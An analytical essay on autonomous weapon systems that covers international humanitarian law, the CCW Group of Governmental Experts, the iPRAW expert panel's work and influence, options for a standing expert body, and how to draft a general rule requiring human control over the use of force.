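# An international expert panel on autonomous weapons and the duty to design them for human control

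## Autonomous weapons and the law that governs them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree over whether the existing law of armed conflict is enough or whether they need a new rule. From 2017 to 2022, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW, or the Panel), an independent group of experts with no regulatory power, advised those talks. It recommended that states require human control over the use of force and that the makers of a weapon build the means of control into it.

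### What makes a weapon autonomous

Armed forces divide an attack into steps called the targeting cycle. They find a possible target, fix its position, track it, select it for attack, engage it with force and then assess the effect. These steps still apply during the mission even when planners chose the target well in advance, because conditions on the ground keep changing after planning ends. *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of an F-16 on its way to strike a military compound with satellite-guided bombs.

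Machines have long done parts of this work. A drone that flies from one waypoint to the next by satellite navigation is doing some of the finding, and the F-16's bomb steers itself to its coordinates. Neither is an autonomous weapon on that account, because a person still chose what to hit. An autonomous weapon runs the whole cycle, including the two steps that the ICRC calls the critical functions: selecting a target and engaging it. The debate centres on those two because, as Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, explains, most of the effects that people worry about come from giving up human control over them. (Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, sat on the Panel himself.)

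According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, an autonomous weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates it therefore chooses a kind of target, and usually an area and a period, but not which object the weapon will hit or when. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine works the same way, with weight or contact as the trigger, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

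In 2024 the states in the Geneva talks provisionally accepted a working description along these lines. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed it as a sign that views were converging.

### Weapons already in service

By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire on incoming missiles without a human pulling the trigger. The Patriot air-defence system can also fire without human input. Sauer's clearest case is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which circles over an area until a target appears. Harpy selects and attacks radars without any human supervision.

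Some states tried early on to keep guns like Phalanx out of the discussion by calling them "automatic". They argued that an automatic system stays in one place and repeats a few programmed actions within tight limits, while an autonomous one has more time and room for manoeuvre. Sauer answers that engineers do not make this distinction. The car industry's standard has six levels of driving "automation" and describes the top one as full vehicle "autonomy".

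Armed forces have mostly used these weapons with restraint. According to the ICRC, they are usually used against missiles, radars and warships, and in places without civilians, and almost all the systems have a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the major exception. Supervised air defence has still caused disasters. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on such weapons, cites this case as a warning.

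Armed forces have recently sought to use autonomy in new places and against new targets. The ICRC points to swarms, AI in targeting and "offensive" loitering munitions, all of which extend autonomous weapons beyond empty seas and defence against missiles in flight. GIGA (2026), a paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, reports heavy use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. But its own table lists two loitering munitions for Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, and classes both as having a "human in the loop". Many of the drones in these wars are probably not autonomous in the critical functions, though the step to autonomy may be small. Sauer notes that if a drone already has the sensors and the means to act, autonomy is mainly a matter of software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

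### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons apart from the treaties on mines, but its general rules apply to them, as states confirmed in 2019. Under those rules, a weapon is unlawful in all circumstances if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The harder questions come from three duties that apply to each attack.

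Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may strike only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship meets both conditions more or less permanently, whereas a hotel meets them only while troops are staying in it. A person's status can change in seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection the moment they surrender or a wound leaves them defenceless.

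Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This judgement is based on what the attacker can foresee before the strike. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. The attacker must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

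People bear these duties. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of them, addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At a workshop that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held, described in SIPRI (2023), participants gave four reasons why a commander cannot hand them over to a machine:

- some rules expressly address humans;
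- nobody can transfer accountability to a machine;
- some rules need judgements of context that do not reduce to technical indicators;
- unlimited reliance on machines would offend the Martens Clause, an old provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where treaties are silent.

SIPRI concludes that IHL permits only limited reliance on autonomous weapons, and that states still dispute where the limit lies.

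A soldier who fires at a truck makes these judgements while looking at it. The operator of an autonomous weapon makes them at activation, before knowing where or what the weapon will strike. The ICRC concludes that the operator must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and must allow for any reasonably foreseeable change.

The gap affects each duty differently. If a weapon targets the utility trucks an enemy has requisitioned to move soldiers, it may strike a matching truck that is carrying a fleeing family, because such trucks are military objectives only while they serve that military use. A profile built on a submarine's sonar signature carries much less of this risk, because a merchant ship's signature is very different. To judge proportionality, the operator has to estimate the harm to whoever happens to be near an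 unknown object at an unknown time, and the value of the strike is uncertain too. The ICRC accepts that when several strikes serve one finite operation, such as breaking an air-defence network by destroying its radars, the commander may weigh each in light of the whole operation. Unconnected strikes each need their own justification. The duty to call off an attack means little if the operator cannot see that circumstances have changed or cannot stop the weapon.

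The ICRC's conclusion depends on the premise that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Others hold that it begins only when a target sets off the sensors. The ICRC replies that no human is making a decision at that later point, so the assessments the law requires of humans must come earlier. That seems right, but it does not settle how much uncertainty a commander may accept, and the ICRC is itself campaigning for a treaty with strict limits.

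Defenders of autonomy argue that machines can hold their fire longer than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger and have no instinct to save themselves, and that they might one day be better at distinguishing civilians from fighters. Sauer thinks current technology cannot do this and leaves open whether later technology will. Better recognition would reduce mistakes, but it would not by itself let a commander know, when activating the weapon, the military value of a strike two hours later or who will be nearby.

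### The Convention and its expert group

States have taken up these problems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, call it an umbrella treaty, meaning that its specific bans and limits are in protocols and the parties can add more. The five protocols so far cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A sixth could cover autonomous weapons.

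The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a protocol. Consensus has worked at least once for a new technology, when the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. Sauer explains that these lasers were a niche weapon and states gave up little, which is hardly true of autonomy. The CCW also restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most states found the result too weak for anti-personnel mines and banned them in a separate treaty in 1997.

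The CCW took up autonomous weapons after Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for urgent action in a 2013 report. Brazil and France suggested that it do so, and experts met informally from 2014 to 2016 (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mainly of government delegations, but states outside the Convention, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. The GGE can only make recommendations, and the parties decide whether to adopt a protocol.

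The group's main early product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. The first four come closest to the matter of control. IHL applies in full to these weapons. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on their use, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. The interaction of human and machine should ensure that any use is lawful, and states must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. The fifth calls for a legal review, a state's own examination of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Two more deal with security against theft, hacking and proliferation, and with risk assessment during design and testing. The rest are a mixed lot:

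- states should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law;
- they should not describe the machines as if they were people;
- they should not hamper peaceful uses;
- the CCW is an appropriate place for the discussion.

Germany's foreign ministry called the eleven principles a "politically binding regulation", while campaigners found them redundant. Sauer counts only five as legal in nature and finds no reference to ethics in any. None of the principles obliges a state to keep a weapon under human control, and they leave open whether a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law should follow.

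Since 2024 the GGE has worked on a rolling text, a draft that its chair revises from session to session. The group's mandate, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Blanchard and Goussac, the group had until the end of 2026 to finish, and its chair was to report to a review conference of the parties late that year.

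### Why human control rather than a list of weapons

In earlier arms control, negotiators usually defined a class of weapon, agreed how to count it and capped the number. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear arms, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did it with military hardware such as tanks. Many delegations in Geneva expected to do the same, and spent the first two or three years looking for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the official term). Sauer writes that some complained about the missing definition to stall.

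He thinks the search was misconceived. Almost any weapon can take on autonomous functions, so there is no separate class of hardware to list. An inspector cannot tell from the outside how far a drone depends on a human operator. Its components, some of them pure software, may be spread over a network, which makes it unclear where the weapon begins and ends. GIGA adds that controls on nuclear and chemical weapons work because these need special materials and factories, whereas anyone can write software anywhere and send it across a border. A cap would also restrict weapons that few people want to forbid, like the gun that protects a ship's crew from missiles.

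This is a strong case against counting weapons but a weaker one against banning them. The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by a person, and it bans all such mines rather than capping their number. The ICRC wants similar bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. Blanchard and Goussac report growing support for a "two-tiered" approach of this sort, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Still, outsiders would struggle to verify such a ban, because a target profile is software that an owner could rewrite overnight. Human control would be just as hard to verify, since an inspector cannot see it from the outside either.

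Sauer replaces the category with a rule for when a machine may perform a step in the targeting cycle and when a person must. Article 36 had already named this idea "meaningful human control". In 2019, iPRAW defended it before the GGE by comparing two weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. The first shoots down incoming munitions, and the second also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision could be enough control for the first. For the second, a person must understand the situation at the source, which may be a schoolyard, and make a legal judgement before the weapon fires back. A requirement of human control reflects this legally important difference, whereas a definition of autonomy puts both weapons in the same category.

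Sauer's article says this way of thinking was gaining ground among states and campaigners by 2021, even though Russia saw no need for new law and the United States wanted to keep exploring lawful uses of autonomy. This thinking has lasted, and the December version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) has a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" directly after the one on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

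iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) puts human control at the core of any regulation. It proposes that states adopt a short, abstract general rule that obliges them to keep human control over the use of force, without naming particular weapons or technical standards. States would then work out what the rule requires for particular weapons and situations in further documents, such as annexes, guidelines or collections of practices. Developers would have a duty to design each weapon so that its operator can understand what is happening during the operation and has a real possibility of changing or stopping the use of force in time.

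## How to set up an expert body on autonomous weapons

Negotiating a rule on human control takes knowledge that few diplomats have, such as how software classifies sensor data or how reliably one person can supervise several machines. According to iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), delegations in the GGE come mainly from foreign and defence ministries and only sometimes draw on outside experts. The group's 2024 to 2026 mandate called for "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects" (quoted by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), but it created no body to supply that expertise. Germany had already tried to fill this gap in 2017 by funding a panel of outside experts.

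### Five years in Berlin

The Panel began work in March 2017, eight months before the GGE's first formal meeting. The German Foreign Office paid for it. Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a foreign-policy research institute in Berlin, at first organised it with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which does much of its research for the American armed forces. By 2021 SWP was running the Panel alone. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) set out the original plan, which was to hold seven two-and-a-half-day meetings and finish by the end of 2018. The Panel later extended its term to June 2022.

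The 2017 report lists twenty members at institutions in thirteen countries, including Russia, China, India, Israel and South Africa. Most worked at universities or think tanks, and their fields included engineering, law, ethics and the analysis of military operations. Nine worked in Germany or the United States, and none worked in Latin America, where several governments want a treaty.

Meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Members tried to agree on recommendations and then published them. In 2017 they also promised to "highlight the major threads of debate" among members if necessary. The GGE's mandate guided their agenda, but the Panel had no official role in the CCW.

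Its papers came out in this order:

- August 2017: *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* discusses the state of the technology and "boxed autonomy", the idea of letting a weapon act alone within fixed limits of time and area.
- November 2017: *Focus on Computational Methods* explains machine learning and how an error in one step of the targeting cycle carries over into the next. It also describes a bind for commanders, who need a predictable weapon although an enemy can exploit predictability.
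- March 2018: *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* turns from the machine to its operator and makes human control the main requirement.
- August 2018: *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* adds the ethical grounds for control, human dignity among them.
- 2018: *Concluding Report* collects the recommendations to the GGE. The title fits the original plan to stop that year.
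- 2019: *Focus on Human Control* connects control to IHL and to the legal meaning of "attack".
- 2019: *Verifying LAWS Regulation* gives a short overview of how states could verify a binding treaty.
- April 2020: *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* looks outside the CCW, at controls on the sale of weapons and components.
- 2020: *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS* condenses the recommendations into four pages.
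- September 2020: *Commentary on the GGE's Guiding Principles* responds to the GGE's eleven principles.
- 2021: *Building Blocks* updates the recommendations and contains the proposal for a general rule with further documents.
- August 2021: *Focus on National Regulations* compares the rules of China, Japan, Russia, the United States, and Germany together with the EU.

SWP followed with a podcast on 2 June 2022, *From Eye in the Sky to Killer Robots*, whose guests included German, Austrian and Swiss officials. By then the staff were leaving. Anja Dahlmann, a co-founder who had headed the project, had moved in October 2021 to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Her successor, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, spent part of 2022 at the Austrian foreign ministry and joined the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) in 2023, according to PRIF's profile of her. The German Foreign Office's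 funding for a research cluster at PRIF and two universities runs from January 2023 to December 2026. The cluster draws on several disciplines to study militarily relevant science in general, a much wider remit than the Panel's.

Unfortunately, the Panel's term ended two years before the GGE started on its rolling text in 2024, so the group that had spent five years working out what a rule should contain was absent when states began to draft one.

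### Access and influence

Panel members had little trouble reaching delegates. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes how several of them presented the report on human-machine relations at the UN's Geneva office in April 2018, while the GGE was in session, and how the German ambassador closed the event. The Panel addressed the GGE itself in 2019. In February 2020 Dahlmann was on the same programme in Rio de Janeiro as officials from the United States, Russia, China and Japan.

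It is much harder to show that the Panel changed any state's position. Human control was already a common theme when the Panel started. A year earlier, Moyes (2016) reported in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, written for Article 36, that states were already using the group's phrase in the CCW. The Panel's own version, in which the operator must understand the situation and be able to intervene, was also close to earlier work. In *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (2019), Dahlmann and her SWP colleague Marcel Dickow, both Panel members, say meaningful human control requires an operator who is well enough informed and can change what the machine does, and they cite the Article 36 paper for this.

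iPRAW seems to have followed the debate at least as much as it led it. In November 2017 it still called a definition of autonomous weapons a critical element of the talks and a major part of its own mission. By 2019 it was telling delegates that trying to separate automation from autonomy risked becoming a distraction.

Similar wording is weak evidence that the Panel influenced a state's position, as Brazil's case shows. In August 2020 Brazil submitted two papers to the GGE, one of which says that humans must be able to supervise an attack, intervene in it and deactivate it. This is a lot like the Panel's wording, and Dahlmann had spoken at Brazil's seminar six months earlier. But the papers, reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, credit a joint ICRC and SIPRI report for their definition and for the ways of exercising control. That report's lead author, Vincent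 Boulanin, was a member of the Panel, so some of the Panel's ideas may have reached Brazil through the report, though the papers do not show this.

ICRAC, the academics' group, explicitly welcomed the Panel's distinction between control by design and control in use. But ICRAC is not a state, and its speaker, Asaro, was on the Panel.

Germany paid for the Panel's work, so the Panel's influence should be easiest to find there. In March 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow recommended that the government state what it means by human control, for example in a strategy document from the defence ministry. More than three years later, Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reported that Germany still had no national position and suggested the Panel's studies as guidance for developing one. They suggest that disagreement between the Foreign Office and the defence ministry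 may be part of the reason for the delay. Germany had meanwhile backed a French proposal to ban "fully" autonomous weapons, meaning those that can modify their own mission, and to regulate "partially" autonomous ones. This distinction depends on the machine's capabilities, whereas the Panel wanted states to start from what the human must do. In a joint paper to the GGE, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) looked for common ground in the eleven guiding principles, a declaration from the 2021 review conference and recent proposals by GGE members.

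The public record supports only the claim that the Panel explained the subject to delegates and gave them a clearer vocabulary for it. Private advice is rarely documented, so the Panel may have had more influence through Dahlmann, who advised the German parliament and government.

### Mandate and money

A founder has to decide early whether states should commission the body. The Panel had no commission, so delegations could ignore its papers without giving a reason. But no delegation could block its creation or veto a member, as any might have done in an official CCW body, where the parties act by consensus.

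In its 2020 papers, Brazil proposed a compromise in which the GGE would invite the UN Institute for Disarmament Research to act as the hub for a network of legal experts. The network would identify gaps in the law and report to the GGE, which could pass the report on to the review conference. This would at least get the experts' findings onto the agenda. A duty to reply in writing would do more. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Director-General publishes responses to the scientific board's reports, so states can see which advice the organisation took.

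The mandate should probably name the subject but leave the forum open, because talks can move from one forum to another. Blanchard and Goussac found in 2025 that the CCW was still the leading forum and that new processes were gaining importance alongside it.

Funding from a single state raises doubts about a panel's independence. The Panel, which Germany funded, stated that its findings did not reflect the views of any government, but its staff's conduct is better evidence of independence. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, who ran the project, openly criticised Germany and France for limiting their proposal to "lethal" weapons, since other weapons can also cause great suffering. There is little sign that Germany dictated the Panel's conclusions. However, a sole funder can still end the work by withdrawing its money. To reduce that risk, several governments with opposing views on a treaty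 could pay into a common fund for a fixed term that outlasts the negotiation. It would help if defence ministries contributed too, since they buy the weapons and, in Germany's case, may have delayed the national position.

### Members, secrets and dissent

The Panel's August 2021 study relied entirely on unclassified sources. Critics can reasonably object that outsiders who have never seen a weapon's interface or test results should not tell states how to design one.

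How much an expert body needs access to secret information depends on its job. The general principles of supervising machines are not secret. Asaro pointed out to the GGE that there were more than thirty years of research on how people supervise machinery and more than a hundred on how they reason. An expert body can use that research to say what an operator needs in order to notice a mistake and stop an attack. But it would need access to secret information to judge whether a particular missile meets that requirement, and should not claim to judge this without it.

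The OPCW's board once ran into this limit despite its official status. In its advice for the treaty's 2013 review conference, it said it had too little information to comment on the existence or properties of Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that a former Soviet scientist had described. In 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

An expert body can learn more about actual weapon designs if it accepts a narrower membership. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues describe a NATO working party, set up in 2020, whose researchers advise on putting human control into practice. In the same year, Airbus and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE launched a commission on the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, a European project that includes autonomous functions. Its members come from ministries, the military and several academic fields, and part of their job is to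 see that ethical guidelines are implemented in the technology. Neither body could easily admit a Chinese or Russian member. The Panel had members from both countries, including a researcher at China's National University of Defense Technology, and an American laboratory would be very unlikely to show classified work to that group. A founder who wants both broad membership and access to designs could keep the main body international and unclassified, and let each state have its own cleared experts apply the shared criteria at home.

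Delegates give some weight to consensus among such different people because it suggests that a point does not depend on nationality. But consensus can also produce statements that everyone accepts only because they leave the disputed questions open. Negotiators particularly need to know where experts disagree and why, for example on when an attack begins. It would be better to publish the majority view together with reasoned dissents, which members could leave unsigned if signing might cause them trouble at home.

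States are unlikely to let experts make binding decisions about weapons, but experts could do more than advise. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, certain technical changes take effect if the Executive Council, which is made up of states, recommends them and no party objects within 90 days. An expert body on autonomous weapons could draft changes to the technical documents for a similar procedure, in which silence would count as agreement.

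### Four models and their precedents

Existing bodies show what states and private institutes have been willing to set up.

| Body | Founder | Members | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPRAW | SWP and the Johns Hopkins laboratory, with German money, 2017 | about twenty researchers | recommendations to the GGE |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | the Netherlands, 2023 | an international group of commissioners | a guidance report, 2025 |
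| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | the Chemical Weapons Convention | 25 individuals whom the Director-General picks from states' nominees | advice to the Director-General and, through that office, to states |
| Group of Scientific Experts | the disarmament conference in Geneva, 1976 | scientists whom governments sent | the design and trials of a network to detect nuclear tests |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | the UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 individuals whom the Assembly appoints | yearly assessments of non-military AI |
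| OPCW inspectorate | the Chemical Weapons Convention | salaried staff | findings on particular sites |

An independent advisory group is the quickest to create, since it needs only one willing government and one institute. The Global Commission followed the German arrangement, with Dutch backing and a think tank in The Hague as its secretariat. Its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, covers military AI as a whole. A similar group on autonomous weapons could draft the general rule and sample documents before states are ready to negotiate them, but states would not have to consider its work once negotiations began.

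A technical group written into a treaty can do more to keep the rules up to date. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, so the board's existence does not depend on a yearly grant. A similar board for autonomous weapons could revise the technical documents when sensors or interfaces change and answer questions from states without their own laboratories.

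The seismologists are an even more useful model. The conference in Geneva set up their group twenty years before there was a test-ban treaty, to work out how countries could jointly detect underground explosions. They wrote reports and ran large international trials in which stations around the world exchanged data. Their mandate excluded the political question of whether such a network was good enough to verify a ban. Specialists on autonomous weapons could run comparable trials with simulated weapons. They could measure, for example, how often operators notice that a civilian vehicle has entered the area and how long they take to stop the attack. Nobody would have to reveal a secret design, and states would have figures to debate.

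Proposals for an instrument on autonomous weapons have said little about such a board. Brazil's outline of a protocol mentions mechanisms for verification, compliance, transparency and enforcement, and review meetings that could adapt the treaty, but no standing group of experts. *The Debate on a Regulation of LAWS* (Dahlmann, 2024) includes an "advisory board" in its sketch of a framework that puts general rules in binding law and specifications in non-binding documents. The sketch, which cites the Panel's 2021 paper, is part of an outline for a talk and leaves the board's membership and powers open.

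An intergovernmental scientific panel would have more authority and a wider membership. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary of each report line by line. If military powers had the same right over a text on their own weapons, they would probably use it to remove anything awkward. Members of the UN's new panel on AI serve in a personal capacity instead, but the General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters. It could assess civilian research on, for example, how reliably machines recognise objects, but it would need a new mandate to take up autonomous weapons. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so it could set up a sister panel for military AI over the objections of a few states, though those states might then refuse to cooperate with it.

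Only an agency with inspectors could check compliance on site. The OPCW's inspectors could watch governments destroy their declared chemical weapons because these were physical objects that could be counted. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another country, but no state did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years. An agency for autonomous weapons would have to persuade armed forces to open their software to foreigners. States that have not yet agreed on the rule are unlikely to accept this, so a founder should not make inspectors a condition for starting.

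An independent group that runs its own trials seems the best choice until there is a treaty. Ideally, it would have a standing invitation to report to the negotiators. The treaty could then make the group a permanent board.

### Experts as a reason for delay

Campaigners have reason to be suspicious when governments ask for more expertise. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, described how nine years of UN talks ended in "another hollowed out report", although most participating delegations supported a coherent legal response. The pattern was similar in September 2026, when the GGE concluded three more years of work with a final report that, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), was significantly watered down, even as a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules.

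Missing knowledge explains little of the lack of progress in the talks. Russia boycotted the March 2022 session, and the group could not agree on anything without it. An expert body could not have changed Russia's position, and a government that wants to stall can cite an unfinished study as easily as a missing definition.

The test-ban seismologists' experience supports both sides of this argument. They worked for eighteen years before the Geneva conference opened negotiations in 1994, and for much of that time governments could point to technical progress while putting off a treaty. But once the politics changed, states completed the text in less than three years, with a monitoring system that drew heavily on the group's work. Waiting is harder to justify for autonomous weapons, because armed forces are developing them while the talks go on. Brazil argued in 2020 that it was meaningless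 to wait for the technology to develop further before negotiating. A founder can reduce the risk of delay by giving the experts narrow questions with fixed deadlines, and by having states agree in advance that negotiations will start or continue whether or not the answers are ready.

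## How to write a general rule on human control

By 2019 most states in the GGE accepted that human control mattered, but they disagreed on how much of it a weapon needs and at what stage. iPRAW set two minimum requirements, which it calls situational understanding (the operator knows what is happening) and options for intervention (the operator can change or stop it in time). Both have to be present in the weapon's design and in the way armed forces use it, which makes four conditions:

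| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational understanding | Sensors and an interface show the target area, the weapon's current mode and the reason for its output | A trained person is watching, with recent information and enough time to follow events |
| Options for intervention | Controls and communication links let a person change or halt the weapon before it strikes | Orders give that person the authority to intervene, and the operation leaves time to do so |

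The design has to show the operator both the weapon's condition and its surroundings, because the weapon may malfunction or be hacked, civilians may arrive, or a soldier may surrender. Operators should also be able to see why the weapon produced a particular result, for example that it marked a vehicle because of the heat of its engine, though the Panel does not expect them to understand the software. If something fails at any step of the targeting cycle, the weapon should stop using force at once and clearly show the operator what to do next.

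When a weapon is in use, the operator's understanding depends on staffing, training and the pace of the operation. A good display helps little if one operator supervises forty drones, or if the pictures of the target area are six hours old.

Intervention can also fail because of either the weapon's design or the procedures for using it. If a weapon flies beyond radio contact, the operator can't intervene, whatever their orders. Even an excellent stop control is useless if the operator needs permission from headquarters and the answer takes longer than the flight.

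None of the four conditions makes up for the lack of another. An operator who understands the situation but cannot stop the weapon can only watch the mistake happen. An operator with a stop button but a poor display has to guess when to press it. An article on Just Security, a website about law and national security, warns that interfaces which hide uncertainty or limit the override make intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

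The drafters also have to decide whose control counts. The Panel usually speaks of an operator or commander but accepts that several people may share the authority. The *Just Security* article goes further and describes control as spread across design, command and operation. That is realistic, since the engineer who wrote the target profile will not be in the operations room, but it means that each of them can blame someone else after a bad strike. A useful test from the Panel's 2018 report on human-machine relations is whether the operator has enough control for the outcome to reflect the operator's intention, because otherwise it is hard to hold anyone accountable (iPRAW).

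### The interceptor and the counterattack

The two weapons that iPRAW compared before the GGE show why a rule cannot demand the same control everywhere. Suppose both protect a base from mortar fire, but one only intercepts the incoming rounds while the other also fires back.

An interceptor's radar can identify a shell as a munition by its speed and arc, since nothing civilian flies like that, and the shell's status won't change before the interceptor fires. Nobody has time to judge each shell separately, so people make most of the decisions earlier, when engineers choose a narrow target profile and a commander decides to switch the system on. An operator then watches for malfunctions and for friendly aircraft, such as those that Patriot batteries hit by mistake in 2003.

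To fire back, the second weapon calculates the launch point from the shell's arc, but the coordinates don't show who is there. The mortar crew may have driven off, or may have fired from the courtyard of an apartment block. Even if the crew is still there, someone has to weigh the value of hitting it against the harm to the neighbours. So a person needs a current view of the launch point, perhaps from a drone, and has to make the legal judgement before the weapon fires.

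This takes time, and a mortar crew can be gone within minutes, so the army will lose some targets that an automatic counterattack would have hit. A general rule would therefore meet the most resistance here. Sauer thinks speed is arguably the main motive for autonomy in weapons, because autonomy removes the delay between a remote operator's command and the machine's response.

An army could build one system that intercepts automatically but asks for approval before it fires back, so it makes sense to attach the rule to each use of force rather than to the whole weapon. The setting also matters. Sauer compares a frigate's combat system, which fires only at anti-ship missiles, for brief periods and on the open sea, with an AI-assisted tank gun in a city. He counts the frigate's system as under human control even though it selects and engages targets by itself. For the tank gun, human control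 would require a person who knows the situation to trigger every shell.

### When an attack begins

Much of IHL regulates "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Interception is therefore also an attack. The definition does not specify when an attack starts, and how much a rule on human control requires depends partly on that.

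Dahlmann, whose notes for the Panel appear in the FUNAG volume, argues that the decisive moment is the last human decision needed to select and engage a target. For example, a loitering munition might circle for two hours. If the operator has to confirm the target, the last decision comes shortly before the strike and concerns one truck on a screen. If the designers remove that step, the last decision moves back to the launch and concerns any truck of that type in the area over the next two hours. The person launching the munition then chooses a class of targets instead of a specific object, and their judgement about civilian harm may be out of date by the time of the strike.

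Dahlmann says that launch or activation does not define this moment, whereas the ICRC says that an attack begins at activation. The two positions are still close, because the ICRC defines activation as the point after which the weapon needs no further human intervention to select and engage targets, which is nearly the same as the last necessary human decision. As a precedent, the ICRC cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine. Both disagree more with those who think the attack starts only when a target sets off the sensors.

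Dahlmann touches on a problem with treating launch as the start of an attack. Distinction and proportionality bind the people who plan an attack, but once it is under way, how these principles apply depends to some extent on what is feasible. If the attack lasts from launch to impact, most of the munition's flight falls into this second phase. A manufacturer could leave out the radio link, and the commander could then truthfully say that calling off the strike was not feasible. A rule that requires options for intervention by design would close this gap, which is probably the best legal argument for including design in the rule.

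States also have to settle how much one attack covers. Suppose a carrier drone releases ten small munitions over a valley during a six-hour period. The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack. On this view, the commander has to assess all ten in advance, because one activation starts them all. Others could call the whole six hours a single attack. One decision at the start would then satisfy a rule that requires control "over each attack", and the same reasoning could apply to an operation that lasts a week and covers a whole province.

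### Rival wordings

Article 36 has called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper from 2016 that she wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no control in a substantive sense. The paper treats "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the concept, and suggests four elements:

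- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context;
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes place this control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement. A general's order for a whole campaign would not count, and a weapon would need a new human order before each attack. This would stop the carrier drone after its first attack, unless states define all ten strikes as one attack. The interceptor could be allowed, since one attack may involve force against several objects. However, Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how close together in space and time those objects must be.

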